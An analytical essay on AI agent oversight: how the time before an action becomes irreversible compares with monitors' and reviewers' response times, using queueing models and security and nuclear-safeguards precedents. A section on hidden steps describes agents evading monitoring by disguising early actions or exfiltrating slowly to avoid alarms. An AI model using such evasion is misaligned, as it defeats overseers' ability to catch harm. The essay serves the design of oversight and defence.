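# Time to irreversibility and how fast the oversight of AI agents must react

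## The claim and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools rather than only producing text. Companies let agents run commands, edit files, manage cloud servers and carry out financial transactions. These actions need an overseer, which may be a person, a simple program or another AI model. The overseer must catch a harmful action early enough to prevent or repair the damage, and the time available varies enormously from one harm to another.

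Two agents that run on the same model and compute equally fast can leave people very different amounts of time to react. Suppose one deletes a company's main database with a single command. If the company has no backup, nobody can react in time. The other starts copying a very large file to an outside server over a slow network link, which takes hours. Somebody who notices after half an hour can still cut the connection, leaving the outside server with only a fragment of the file.

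The explanation is the time between two events. The *first detectable step* is the earliest action that the monitoring in place could recognise as a sign of the coming harm. The *point of no return* is the last moment when stopping or undoing the action would still prevent lasting harm. The time between them is the *window*, or time to irreversibility. The *response time* also starts at the first detectable step, and is the time overseers need to flag the step, decide what to do, and make the stop or undo take effect.

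The claim is that oversight is fast enough when its response time is shorter than the window, and that the agent's speed matters only to the extent that it shortens the window.

Both ends of the window depend on the deployment as much as on the action. A company that logs its outgoing traffic can notice the copying within minutes, while one that logs nothing may learn of it only when the file turns up for sale. In that case it had no window, however long the copying took. At the other end, a cloud provider that keeps deleted databases for a week moves the point of no return to a week after the deletion. That week is an *undo period*, the time after an action during which the system that carried it out can still reverse it.

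Response time is longer than reaction time in the everyday sense. TinyFish's *The intervention horizon as a design parameter*, a vendor's newsletter, gives a second-hand account of a driving-simulator study with 79 participants. Those who had been reading or watching a video took hold of the wheel again as quickly as those who had watched the road, but they then steered worse, straying 8 to 9 centimetres farther from the middle of the lane. Clicking "approve" on an agent's action is the equivalent of taking hold of the wheel. Organisations add further delays. According to a May article in SiliconANGLE (2026), the meetings, audits and legal reviews of ordinary corporate governance take hours to months.

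Manheim and Homewood (2025) make nearly the same claim in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They list speed mismatch as one way supervision fails, in which the "time-to-harm" is shorter than the control system's reaction time or, if a person is involved, the time that person needs to understand and react. The window, by contrast, ends at the point of no return. In their example of bank fraud, a bank sometimes discovers a fraudulent payment only after it has gone through but still manages to reverse it, so it reacts too late to prevent the harm but within the window.

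The claim needs two qualifications. First, reacting in time is necessary but not sufficient. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button doesn't help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Even a team with three hours to react cannot use them if it doesn't understand what it is looking at. Second, some harms have no single point of no return. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Every further minute gave more people a chance to look. With such *accumulating harm*, which grows with every moment of delay, a quicker response always helps. How much it helps depends on how fast the harm grows, which need not be related to how fast the agent computes.

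### Blocking review and after-the-fact review

In *blocking review*, an overseer must finish checking an action before the system carries it out. In *after-the-fact review*, the overseer checks the action once it is done.

Reviewing an agent's work after the fact is often good enough. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. One agent was supposed to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used the speed of a single fly instead, and by luck the result fell within the permitted error. The team found the shortcut when it reviewed the run, which was soon enough because a wrong average in a test does no damage and the team could run the task again. But Passi and Singh warn that finding a failure only after the run leaves less time to intervene, or none.

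When the window between the first sign of harm and the point of no return is near zero, after-the-fact review comes too late to stop the harm from becoming irreversible, even if the monitor needs only a millisecond. Only blocking review can still prevent it.

In blocking review, the action waits for the reviewer. If a person takes an hour to decide whether an agent may delete a database, the work is delayed but no data is lost. So a near-zero window before an action becomes irreversible does not by itself require a fast overseer. It requires a check before the action, and that check has to be fast only if the work cannot wait.

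In legal scholarship, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly calls for agents that perform irreversible actions to have confirmation prompts before high-impact actions and undo capabilities where they are technically feasible. To limit the delay, it also proposes that the software trace which of the agent's planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval, suspend only those, and let the rest continue. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), emergency measures such as kill-switches and rollbacks may be useless once an agent has done something consequential that nobody can reverse, which is a reason not to rely on them instead.

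The main drawback of blocking review is that it uses up human attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks under a rule that lets an agent read and make exactly restorable changes but requires a person's approval for everything else. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the rule would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 tool calls, or roughly one in five. It flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, but in 11 of those only because they had set it to treat any fetching of a web page as a possible leak.

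One prompt for every five actions is probably too many for anyone to answer carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible when agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The window is another way to choose those points. An action that can be undone for a week can go ahead and be reviewed the next day, so prompts can be kept for actions with no such undo period.

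### The machine-speed view

Many people who build or sell these systems argue instead that oversight has to be automated and as fast as the agents, because agents work at machine speed.

In Communications of the ACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, the engineer Rahul Chandel describes how his team's messaging platform delivered two million notifications a second across 47 markets, while every new algorithm set off weeks of legal and compliance review. He concludes, "Governance must move at machine speed too." Emre Kazim, whose company Holistic AI sells AI governance, points in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) to flash crashes and runaway advertising spending, which spread before people realised anything was wrong. Human review of such failures, he writes, "explains them after the damage is done", and he cites research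 in favour of automated oversight "at parity" with the systems it monitors. An author from the infrastructure company Redpanda argues in an O'Reilly essay that a rogue employee can type only so fast and knows only so many systems, whereas a rogue agent will act on its misunderstanding in every system it can reach before anyone notices.

Holistic AI and Redpanda both have a commercial interest in the argument, which the Redpanda author acknowledges. But Mitchell and colleagues, who want to support human overseers rather than replace them, also say that agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

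The view combines two separate claims, that monitors must match the agent's speed and that humans are too slow to play any useful role.

The demand that oversight match an agent's speed conflates the volume a monitor can handle with the delay before it reacts. Okta's *Are you AI-ready?*, a security vendor's post, describes agents that perform 5,000 operations a minute. A monitor that can read only 4,000 a minute falls behind by 1,000 operations each minute. After an hour, new operations are read 15 minutes late, and if the agent keeps going, the delay will eventually exceed any window. A monitor that reads all 5,000, but always ten minutes late, never falls further behind. It is fast enough for a harm with a window of three hours, but not for one with a window of one minute. The monitor therefore has to keep up with the agent's volume, which in practice requires automation, but its delay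 only has to be shorter than the window.

The evidence on human overseers also mostly concerns volume. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies two things that strain human oversight: the amount of activity that agents generate, and reasoning spread over so many handoffs between agents that nobody can follow it. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a single question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read even if the agents had worked more slowly.

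Checking a large volume of traffic also need not take much extra computing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one of its real-time safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis only on what the light check flagged.

Fewer people claim that humans have no useful role than the rhetoric suggests. Okta comes nearest, stating that at 5,000 operations a minute "human oversight is impossible". Kazim wants people to set the thresholds at which a system must escalate or halt, and wants material risks to be escalated to them. In a reply to a critical reader under his article, Chandel limits his proposal to routine decisions such as transaction monitoring. For anything high-stakes, he writes, the system should stop and pass the matter to a person. An automatic halt gives that person time to intervene,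 if it really stops the harm. People are also fast enough when the window for intervening is hours or days long, or when blocking review makes the action wait.

The machine-speed view is right about harms that have a short window and come from actions too numerous to pause one by one. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too quickly for human oversight, so engineers build in the limits beforehand. Even there, the engine's cycle sets the time available for a correction, and a controller with a processor ten times as fast would not change that time.

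### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

The best-known scheme for deciding how strongly to monitor an agent, which does not start from speed, comes from Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a September 2025 report by authors from academia, industry and civil society. The report defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a human.

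How robust the detection should be depends on three factors. *Stakes* are how serious a failure would be. They are high for an agent that handles sensitive financial data or can alter critical code, and low for one that schedules meetings. *Reversibility* is how easily somebody can correct the failure. Irreversible actions include financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications, while work in a test environment counts as reversible. *Affordances* are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that picks and combines its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs closer monitoring than one with a fixed set of tools and no lasting memory. Since no single control catches everything, the scheme places controls before an action, during it, and across several steps.

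This is a sensible way to decide how much monitoring to use, but the published summary leaves out how much time is available to react. Suppose the large file in the opening example is a copy of the customer database, so one agent deletes the company's records and the other sends them to a stranger. The stakes are high in both cases, neither harm can be undone, and the agents may have identical tools. The three factors then give both agents the same rating, even though the deletion needs a check beforehand, while the slow copy takes hours, so an alarm and a person on call would be enough.

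Srikumar, who leads the AI safety programme at Partnership on AI, has since argued with Nguyen that companies should tier their monitoring by risk, as hospitals monitor patients according to the severity of their condition. The comparison is good and could be extended to speed, because hospitals also consider how quickly a patient can deteriorate. A patient with a serious condition that worsens over weeks does not need a nurse at the bedside.

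### Degrees of irreversibility

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. Some leave the outside world unchanged, and some can be undone exactly. Others cannot be undone exactly, but a follow-up action can compensate for them by leaving things in an acceptable state. The rest have no such follow-up, or none that is practical. The scheme borrows from the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into a chain of short ones, each paired with another transaction that compensates for it if a later one fails. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), a cancellation message can compensate for a mistaken notification, but nothing can restore a deleted account archive or reverse a completed financial settlement.

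Exact restoration requires more than a backup. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The last requirement becomes harder to meet as time passes. In their experiments, restoring a file from a saved copy also erased what a colleague had written in the meantime, and removing a database table that an agent had created destroyed a row that somebody had added later. The undo still made everything look as it had before the agent acted, but it could no longer do so without destroying later work.

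Disclosure fails the last requirement as soon as an outsider reads the content, even if the message is later deleted. This helps explain why Waghmare and Sufi put so many tools in the most severe of their five classes. Of the 536 agent tools they sorted, 203 do more than read, and 115 of those are in that class. The labels are drafts and unreliable. When one of the two reviewed a sample of 148 tools with an AI's help, he agreed with the original label for only 75 and chose a more severe one for 67. Much of the disagreement was about who can perform the recovery and whether an outsider might have been watching, which depend on the deployment and can't be settled by a label on the tool. Their format does include an optional field for the length of the undo period, which the three factors lack.

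The length of the window therefore depends on which remedy counts as good enough. Suppose an agent posts a company password on a public page. Once a stranger has read it, the company cannot restore the exact earlier state. But it can prevent lasting harm by replacing the password before anyone uses the old one, so the window stays open until the first misuse. A patient's medical record cannot be replaced in this way, so if the agent posts one instead, the window closes when the first stranger reads it.

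## Calculating the window and the part the agent's speed plays in it

The response time is the sum of D for flagging the first detectable step, A for deciding what to do, and S for making the stop or undo take effect. If W is the length of the window, overseers respond in time when

D + A + S < W

Subtracting A and S from both sides shows that, for the alarm to be useful, it has to come less than W − A − S after the first detectable step.

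Suppose an agent is copying a large file to an outside server, and the window is three hours. The engineer on call needs 45 minutes to work out what is happening, and the network team needs 15 minutes to cut the connection. The alarm must therefore go off within two hours, so a program that reads the traffic logs once an hour is fast enough. If the window were only 50 minutes, W − A − S would be minus ten minutes, and even an instant alarm would come too late. The company would have to let the monitor cut the connection itself, or make the agent wait for approval before it sends anything out. These figures, like all others here without a named source, are illustrative.

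The three parts also depend on the overseer's job. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several jobs that people lump together as "human in the loop", including approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of actions and investigating an incident. Each has its own delay and workload. If an agent asks for permission only after it has done something irreversible, the window has already closed, and the request is "notification rather than control".

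### Agent-paced and externally paced time

A window can be estimated before anything has gone wrong. Skrobanek and Woda (2011), in *Analysis of Timing Requirements for Intrusion Detection and Prevention*, draw an attack as a tree of steps, place the harm at time zero and work backwards, using the shortest time each step can take. In one example, an intruder connects a laptop to a company's internal network and has to log in, pass verification and open the data. The shortest times for those steps add up to the time guards or cameras have to detect the intruder.

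When steps start together and run in parallel, the defence has as long as the slowest one takes, rather than the sum of their times. In another of their examples, an intruder poses as a computer that the victim trusts. The intruder has to flood the trusted computer with connection requests, so that it cannot interfere, and also complete a connection with the victim. Sending the flood a hundred times faster would not shorten the attack if the connection was the slower step.

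Skrobanek and Woda trace the length of each step to things like the system's architecture, the running time of code and the laws of physics. A faster agent can shorten only some of these. So let a be the agent-paced time, which shrinks when the agent thinks or acts faster, and e the externally paced time, which networks, institutions, physics or other people fix. If the agent becomes s times as fast, the window is

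W = a/s + e

Two agents might each leave a window of 180 minutes. After a first suspicious step that the company could have noticed, one agent spends 60 minutes choosing and packing files, and the network then takes 120 minutes to transfer them. The other spends 179 minutes writing and testing commands against a backup system, which then takes one minute to erase the backups. If both agents worked a hundred times as fast, but the network and backup system did not speed up, the copying agent's window would fall to 0.6 + 120 = 120.6 minutes and the erasing agent's window to 1.79 + 1 = 2.79 minutes.

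If overseers can respond within an hour, they can stop the copying agent at any speed, because the transfer alone takes longer than that. They can stop the erasing agent only until it becomes slightly more than three times as fast, when its window falls below an hour. In general, the agent's speed doesn't matter when the response time R is shorter than e. When R is longer than e but shorter than the original window, the overseers are too late once s reaches a/(R − e).

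A company that doesn't know how fast next year's agents will be can plan cautiously by ignoring the agent-paced time and comparing its response time with e alone. It can also make e longer. For example, a backup system that waits a day before carrying out an erase command adds a day to the window, however fast the agent is.

Making the model a hundred times faster also speeds up the whole agent by less than that, because tool calls take time too. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, estimates that in each step the model's call takes tens of seconds for a strong model and the tool's call takes anything from under a second to a few seconds. If the model takes 20 seconds and the tool 2, a hundredfold faster model cuts the step from 22 seconds to 2.2, a tenfold gain. If the erasing agent's 179 minutes consisted of such steps, its window would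 fall to about 19 minutes instead of 2.8, as long as the tools didn't get faster.

Besanson concludes that a check should take no longer than about one tool call and should never need another call to a language model. He argues that a second model would be as unpredictable as the first and would add delay. The delay matters mainly in blocking review, where the check holds up the work. A model that takes 30 seconds to read the logs afterwards is fast enough for the copying agent.

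The formula treats e as fixed, but an agent may be able to choose a route with less externally paced time, for instance by sending only the most valuable tenth of the files. If several routes lead to the same harm, the quickest one determines the window. Finding that route takes skill more than speed, although a fast agent can try more routes.

### Why an average response time is not enough

Response times vary because the engineer on call may be at a desk or asleep. A team whose average response time meets the condition can still fail it often.

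Suppose the response times follow an exponential distribution, a common model of waiting in which most times are short and a few are very long. If the mean is r, the chance that a response takes longer than the window is

exp(−W/r)

A team whose average response time equals the window is late 37% of the time. If the window is 120 minutes and the average response time is 30 minutes, the chance of being late is 1.8% per attempt. Over a hundred harmful attempts, the chance of being late at least once is 84%. To reduce the chance to 0.1% per attempt, the team would need an average response time of about 17 minutes, a seventh of the window.

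These figures assume that the whole response time varies. If cutting the connection always takes 15 minutes on top of a variable part with a mean of 30 minutes, only 105 of the 120 minutes remain for the variable part, and the chance of being late rises to 3%.

Real response times are often more uneven than this. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) examines 150 hacking and malware incidents with exact discovery times, drawn from a public database. Discovery took 198 days on average, and a window of that length would have closed too early in about 28% of cases. An exponential distribution with the same mean would put 10% of discoveries within the first 20 days, but the actual share was 23%, and the slowest discovery took six years. Because the times vary so much, few cases are close to the average. A company that wants to know how often it will be late should count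 the past responses that took longer than its window.

Besanson calls human review "structurally too slow" when the expected wait for a reviewer exceeds the "reversibility window", the time in which somebody can still undo the action without added cost. This test is too lenient because it relies on an average. When reviewers are busy most of the time, an expected wait just short of the window would pass the test even though roughly a third of the decisions came too late.

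His fallback makes up for much of this because the system refuses the action if nobody answers in time. In his worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager and then lapses, so a manager who answers too late loses the company a purchase but cannot let a bad one through.

### How speed returns through volume

*Regulating AI Agents* names agents' "superhuman speed and scale" as obstacles to human oversight. The two often go together, because an agent that works faster usually takes more actions. More actions produce more alerts, and if people have to judge those alerts, D and A grow while the window stays the same. The agent's speed can then make oversight too slow without shortening the window.

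Suppose a reviewer can clear 10 alerts an hour and takes them in order of arrival. The alerts arrive at random, and each takes a random time to judge. In this simplest model of a queue, the average time from an alert's arrival to the decision is

1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of alerts the reviewer can clear in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. When 8 arrive each hour, an alert takes 30 minutes on average. When 9.5 arrive, it takes 2 hours, although the reviewer still has some time to spare. The times in this queue are exponential, so the formula for lateness applies to them directly.

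| Alerts per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time per alert | Chance of missing a 120-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 10 minutes | under 0.001% |
| 6.5 | 65% | 17 minutes | 0.1% |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 1.8% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 14% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 37% |
| 10 or more | 100% | grows without limit | approaches certainty |

When an agent doubles its pace and alerts rise from 4 to 8 an hour, the average time before an alert is handled triples. If the agent then speeds up by another quarter, the reviewer never catches up. To miss the window only once in a thousand alerts, a reviewer has to be idle for about a third of the day, which a manager could easily mistake for overstaffing.

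The average time to answer an alert depends on spare capacity in alerts per hour, and a large team can have enough of it while almost fully busy. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) models a cybersecurity centre where 1,919 alerts arrive each hour and the analysts can clear 1,920. The simple formula gives an average of one hour per alert, which is also the value the model treats as acceptable. That is half the average for a single reviewer who faces 9.5 alerts an hour. Two more alerts an hour would exceed the centre's capacity, but it has a reserve for such days because its analysts normally spend only 80% of their effort on alerts.

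Most items in these queues are harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts involved real attacks. Agents make this worse because they perform so many operations. At the 5,000 operations a minute that Okta describes, a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless operation in a thousand produces 300 false alerts an hour, enough to fully occupy 30 such reviewers. To limit false alerts to 8 an hour for a single reviewer, the monitor could wrongly flag only one operation in 37,500.

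Checking everything more thoroughly doesn't help if the same people have to do it. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), if people review every action to the same depth, their workload grows in proportion to the number of actions. In an experiment it cites, sending people only selected cases caught about 15% more of the true problems than blanket oversight did, at the same rate of false alarms. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds that approval fatigue can make a system that escalates every action less safe than one that escalates fewer.

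The timing of the alerts matters as well as their number. Suppose a faster agent does the same amount of work as before but finishes it in the first few minutes of the day. Its 64 daily alerts, which used to arrive at 8 an hour, now all arrive at nine in the morning, and the reviewer doesn't decide on the last one until 6.4 hours later.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Brazil's instant-payment system, where a bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through. In the simulation, 52% of alerts expired before an analyst decided when the analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day. Moving the same hours to the busy periods cut this to 2%.

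Zeimarani and colleagues then halved the team. With a fixed rule for raising alerts, 77% of alerts expired, compared with only 12% under a rule that raised fewer alerts as the queue grew. The bank stopped 24% of the stolen value before it left under the fixed rule and 40% under the other, but the victims' final losses were about the same. The payments came from simulated people, not AI agents, but the arithmetic of the queue doesn't depend on who sends them.

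When alerts arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. It also suggests planting known errors among the approval requests to measure how many reviewers still catch under a realistic load. Another option is an AI assistant that sorts or drafts decisions, but *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of such workflows, implies that this fixes an overloaded queue only if it reduces the total human attention required below what people can supply. That total includes the time people spend checking the assistant's drafts and repairing the errors that get through.

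### Harm without a deadline

Accumulating harm has no point of no return, so there is no W to compare with the response time. If the harm grows by k every minute, the loss after the first detectable step is

L = k × (D + A + S)

Suppose an agent's mistake exposes 50 customer records a minute. If the company takes two hours to respond, 6,000 records are exposed; if it takes half an hour, 1,500 are. No absolute standard defines a fast enough response, but the company can set its own deadline by deciding how much loss it can bear. If its limit is 1,000 records, it has 20 minutes to stop the exposure.

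When harm accumulates, the machine-speed view is right only if the agent sets the rate. If the agent itself publishes the records, one at a time, an agent a hundred times as fast exposes 5,000 a minute, and the company has 12 seconds to stop it. Trading losses can grow in a similar way, as they did at the broker Knight Capital in 2012. But if the records are on a public page and the harm grows with the number of strangers who visit it, a faster agent doesn't shorten the company's window.

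If k is constant, the average response time is the correct measure, because the extra harm from one slow response is exactly offset by the harm that several quick ones avoid. This no longer holds if k rises. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models tasks that wait for human experts, with a penalty for every moment of delay that rises more and more steeply as the queue grows. If an agent's harm grows this way, for example because each compromised account gives access to several more, one very slow response can add more harm than many quick ones avoid.

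Farhang and Grossklags analyse a case of accumulating harm in which the attacker's speed drops out entirely. Their model builds on an idea that Schwartau introduced in 1999. An attacker breaks into a system at regular intervals, a defender checks it at regular intervals, and each wants to control it for as much of the time as possible. If the defender checks often enough, the attacker holds the system after each break-in for an average of

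(time between checks)/2 + detection time + reaction time

The average window doesn't depend on how long the attack itself takes. Suppose the defender checks every two days and needs a day to detect a break-in and a day to repair it. The attacker then keeps control for three days on average, whether breaking in took a day or 15 minutes. A quicker break-in gives the attacker control sooner, but the average wait until the next check is the same.

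The result depends on the interval between attacks. Farhang and Grossklags let the attacker choose it, and a faster agent might well attack more often. If the interval falls from 30 days to 10, the share of time covered by three days of control rises from a tenth to almost a third. So the agent's speed can still matter by increasing the number of attacks, much as it does with alerts.

### Hidden steps and unknown windows

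An agent can shorten the window by hiding its early steps, even if it acts no faster. The copying agent needs 180 minutes from its first suspicious action to the end of the transfer. Acting a hundred times faster would still leave overseers two hours. If it instead disguises everything before the last 30 minutes as ordinary work, the window is 30 minutes, which is too short for overseers who need an hour.

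The few available figures suggest that defenders often lose to slow attackers. Farhang and Grossklags found only five incidents where the time between the break-in and the first theft of data was known exactly. That time ranged from two days to two months. In the four cases where the discovery time is precise enough to compare, the victim discovered the break-in after the theft, in one case not until a year later. Five cases prove little, and they don't show whether the thieves hid well or the victims watched badly. But a response within a few hours would have been fast enough if anyone had noticed the break-ins when they happened.

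An agent might even slow down to hide. Many alarms detect unusual volumes of traffic, so an agent that spreads its copying over several weeks may never set one off. Nobody would then have time to react, because the slow copying would have gone unnoticed.

I think this objection leaves the claim standing, because the window by definition begins at the first step that the monitoring could recognise.

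The objection is a reason not to calculate the window from network speeds and bank hours alone. A company should start the window at the first step that the agent cannot hide, such as data passing through a router it has no access to. Monitoring may catch something earlier, but the calculation should not depend on it.

The other objection is that W may be unknown in advance. Farhang and Grossklags say there is not enough data on attack timing, and even a well-understood window can vary. In the Brazilian simulation, the time a bank has to recover a stolen payment is random because it depends on how quickly the thieves move the money on and how late the victim reports the theft.

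This uncertainty raises the chance of responding too late. If the window varies exponentially around a mean w of 120 minutes, instead of always being 120 minutes, the chance of being late is r/(r + w), where r is the mean response time. With a mean response time of 30 minutes, that chance rises from 1.8% to 20%, because many windows are now much shorter than the average. Reducing it to 0.1% would require a mean response time of about seven seconds, which no human team could achieve. Someone who knows only the average window therefore has good reason to want very fast monitors.

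Knowing the shortest possible window is more useful. Skrobanek and Woda treat a step of unknown duration as lasting anywhere from zero to infinity, so a cautious calculation of the window counts only steps with a known minimum duration. Overseers can also create such a minimum. If the system guarantees that people can undo every action of a certain kind for an hour, a mean response time of just under nine minutes is enough to meet the 0.1% target, however uncertain the rest of the window is.

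## Older versions of the rule in security, nuclear safeguards, process plants and power grids

Long before AI agents needed oversight, security guards, nuclear inspectors, plant engineers and grid operators each had a version of the rule that a response must take less time than is available. These versions differ in when they start timing and what they leave out, and some of those choices are useful for agents too.

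### Time-based security

The closest relative comes from computer security. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, set out the idea that Farhang and Grossklags later built into their model. A system is secure if

P > D + R

where P is the protection time, for which the defences hold an attacker up, D is the detection time and R is the reaction time. R covers both deciding and stopping, which are A and S in the notation used above.

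In a later article, Schwartau explains the rule with a jewellery shop. Robbers break the plate-glass window with one hammer blow, so P is zero. Sensors detect the break within a second. The alarm takes 20 seconds to dial the police, who need 20 seconds to check the call and 20 more to send a car, which arrives one to four minutes later. The robbers assume the quickest arrival and give themselves two minutes. The shop's exposure, D + R, is then 121 seconds, and the owners must ask how much robbers can take in that time.

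A careful owner plans for the slowest response, even though a careful robber plans for the fastest. Glass that withstood the hammer for two and a half minutes would satisfy the rule only when the response was fast. To satisfy it every night, the glass would have to last longer than five minutes and one second, and a sensor would have to detect the first blow.

Vault makers can state P because they can measure how long a torch of a given temperature takes to burn through the metal. Schwartau argues that nobody can do this for a computer network, where new flaws appear daily and staff install defences wrongly or forget to turn them back on. He therefore sets P to zero for networks. In his example, detecting an intrusion takes 10 seconds, notifying someone takes 2 minutes, getting that person to a keyboard takes 5 minutes and the repair takes 2 minutes, so the intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds.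 He adds that notification alone can take up to 64 hours, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

With P at zero, no response is quick enough, so Schwartau recommends pushing D and R towards zero. The machine-speed view leads to the same advice, but Schwartau gives it because he doesn't know how long the window is, regardless of the attacker's speed. A defender who could show that an attack takes at least three hours would have no reason to follow this advice.

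Nine minutes also looks optimistic. Farhang and Grossklags found 58 hacking and malware incidents with a usable, exact containment time, which averaged about ten days. The database asks for the time since the break-in, but Farhang and Grossklags suspect that many victims instead reported how long the recovery took, which would make the average an estimate of R.

Their model uses Schwartau's three times but gives protection a smaller role. Under his rule, an alarm can go off while the attacker is still breaking in. Farhang and Grossklags pessimistically assume that a check never reveals an attack in progress, which is why the average window above doesn't depend on the length of the attack. In their model, the defender also pays for every check and repair, and the attacker pays for every attack. The best interval between checks therefore depends on their cost as well as on the harm they limit.

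Farhang and Grossklags open their paper with a case in which the only problem was R. On 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked the plane and was heading for Geneva. His announcement made detection easy. The plane landed at 6:02 in the morning without a Swiss escort because the Swiss air force did not operate before eight on weekdays, during lunch breaks or at weekends, so faster jets would not have helped.

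### Intruders and guards

*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on the physical security of buildings, describes a "time race" between an intruder and the guards. The race begins when a sensor first detects the intruder, and barriers are meant to delay him after that. Time he spends climbing a fence with no sensor on it does not count. The handbook therefore recommends keeping valuable items deep inside the building, with as many barriers as possible between them and the first sensor. The walls, roof, floor and doors of each layer should take equally long to penetrate, because an intruder could avoid strong walls by going through one weak door.

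The guards' deadline depends on which loss they have to prevent. In one example from *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a sensor on the outer fence raises the alarm at once. The guards must arrive within about two minutes to catch the intruder before he enters the building, or within about six if they only need to reach the sensitive material before he does.

*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), a training text for people who protect nuclear sites, defines the probability that an alarm comes early enough for guards to interrupt an intruder. The *critical detection point* is the last sensor on the intruder's route that gives the guards enough time to respond before he finishes. The *probability of interruption* is the chance that he sets off at least one sensor up to and including that point.

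Suppose an intruder has to pass three sensors, which work independently of one another.

| Sensor | Time the intruder still needs | Chance of detecting him |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 8 minutes | 50% |
| Building door | 6 minutes | 80% |
| Vault | 2 minutes | 99% |

If the guards need five minutes, the building door is the critical detection point. The fence and door sensors both miss the intruder 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.2), so the probability of interruption is 90%. The vault sensor is the best of the three, but it doesn't count because it would detect the intruder too late for the guards to arrive in time. If the guards needed seven minutes, only the fence would count and the probability would fall to 50%. If they needed 90 seconds, all three would count and it would rise to 99.9%.

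The same calculation would suit AI agents, whose monitors also miss things. A company could list the steps at which a monitor might notice an agent copying a file, exclude those that leave too little time to cut the connection, and combine the chances of detection at the rest. Even an excellent detector at the last step might add nothing to the total.

The guards must overpower the intruder as well as interrupt him, so Matter multiplies the probabilities of the two. If guards who arrive in time win 80% of the fights, the 90% chance of interrupting the intruder in the example becomes a 72% chance of stopping him. Analysts repeat the calculation for every route into the site and rate the site by its worst route.

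The result depends on times that analysts often treat as more certain than they are. The simplest program in Matter's course uses fixed delays and takes the guards' response time from the site's plans, although the program it derives from lets both vary. Wyss and Hendrickson, of Sandia National Laboratories, criticise the traditional method for adding up the time of each task while largely ignoring uncertainty and how stress and a long series of tasks slow people down. Analysts then reduce the delays to worst-case values that are often unrealistic, which makes the estimates highly conservative. That error is tolerable at a nuclear site, where it leads to some unnecessary walls and guards.

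### Nuclear material

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that governments are not secretly diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Their version of the window is the *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. According to the 2001 edition of the agency's safeguards glossary, the time between a diversion and its detection should roughly match the conversion time. The agency derived goals from this guideline, and they determined how often inspectors visited. The goals below applied to states that the agency had not yet cleared of undeclared nuclear activities.

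| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same elements in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same elements in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are cautious. They apply to a state that has already built its secret workshops, practised on substitute materials and tested the other parts of the bomb. They exclude transport and final assembly, which would add time.

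Even so, the goal for metal is too slow by the agency's own figures. If inspectors came every 30 days and a state diverted metal on a random day, the next visit would fall within ten days only a third of the time. A state that knew the schedule could divert the metal just after the inspectors left and have its metal parts 20 days before they returned.

A goal equal to the conversion time also leaves other governments no time to respond. In the general inequality, D alone uses up W, leaving nothing for A and S, which here would mean diplomacy, sanctions or force. Transport and assembly add a little time, but hardly enough for any of these.

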